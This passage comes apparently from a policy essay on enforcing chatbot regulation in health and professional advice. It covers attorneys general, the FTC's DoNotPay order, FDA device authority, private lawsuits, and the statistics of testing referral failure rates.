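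Attorneys general have more lawyers and can use general consumer law without waiting for a chatbot statute. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit will probably be a model for other plaintiffs and show lawmakers what they might prohibit. Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and many run for office, so they may prefer a shocking case to a common one.

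The FTC can act nationwide against false claims. Dechert cites the commission's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI service as working like a human lawyer. The company had to stop making the claim and pay $193,000. The FTC could treat a chatbot presented as a doctor the same way. But if a chatbot is presented accurately, a wrong answer about a blood clot doesn't mean that users were deceived about what it is.

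Only the FDA could demand evidence about a chatbot's answers before anyone gets hurt, and only for products that count as devices. Private plaintiffs sue after an injury. They have the strongest reason to pursue a case and can use court procedures to get the full conversation. State legislatures disagree about how far to rely on private lawsuits. Dechert's early 2026 comparison found bills in Vermont, New Jersey, Washington and Colorado that would let users sue over false mental health credentials. New Hampshire's bill covered every licensed profession but gave users no right to sue, and a Virginia bill that resembled the original S7263 never got out of committee.

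Referral duties may be the easiest to check in advance, because an attorney general's staff can pose as patients, as Pennsylvania's investigator did. The same model answers everyone, so a few hundred scripted conversations about a swollen calf would be evidence about millions of real ones. But a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, and even a very good model will sometimes miss a referral. A statute that penalized every miss would make every company a violator, so it would need to set a tolerable failure rate. If the limit were 1%, a chatbot that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 test conversations without a miss.
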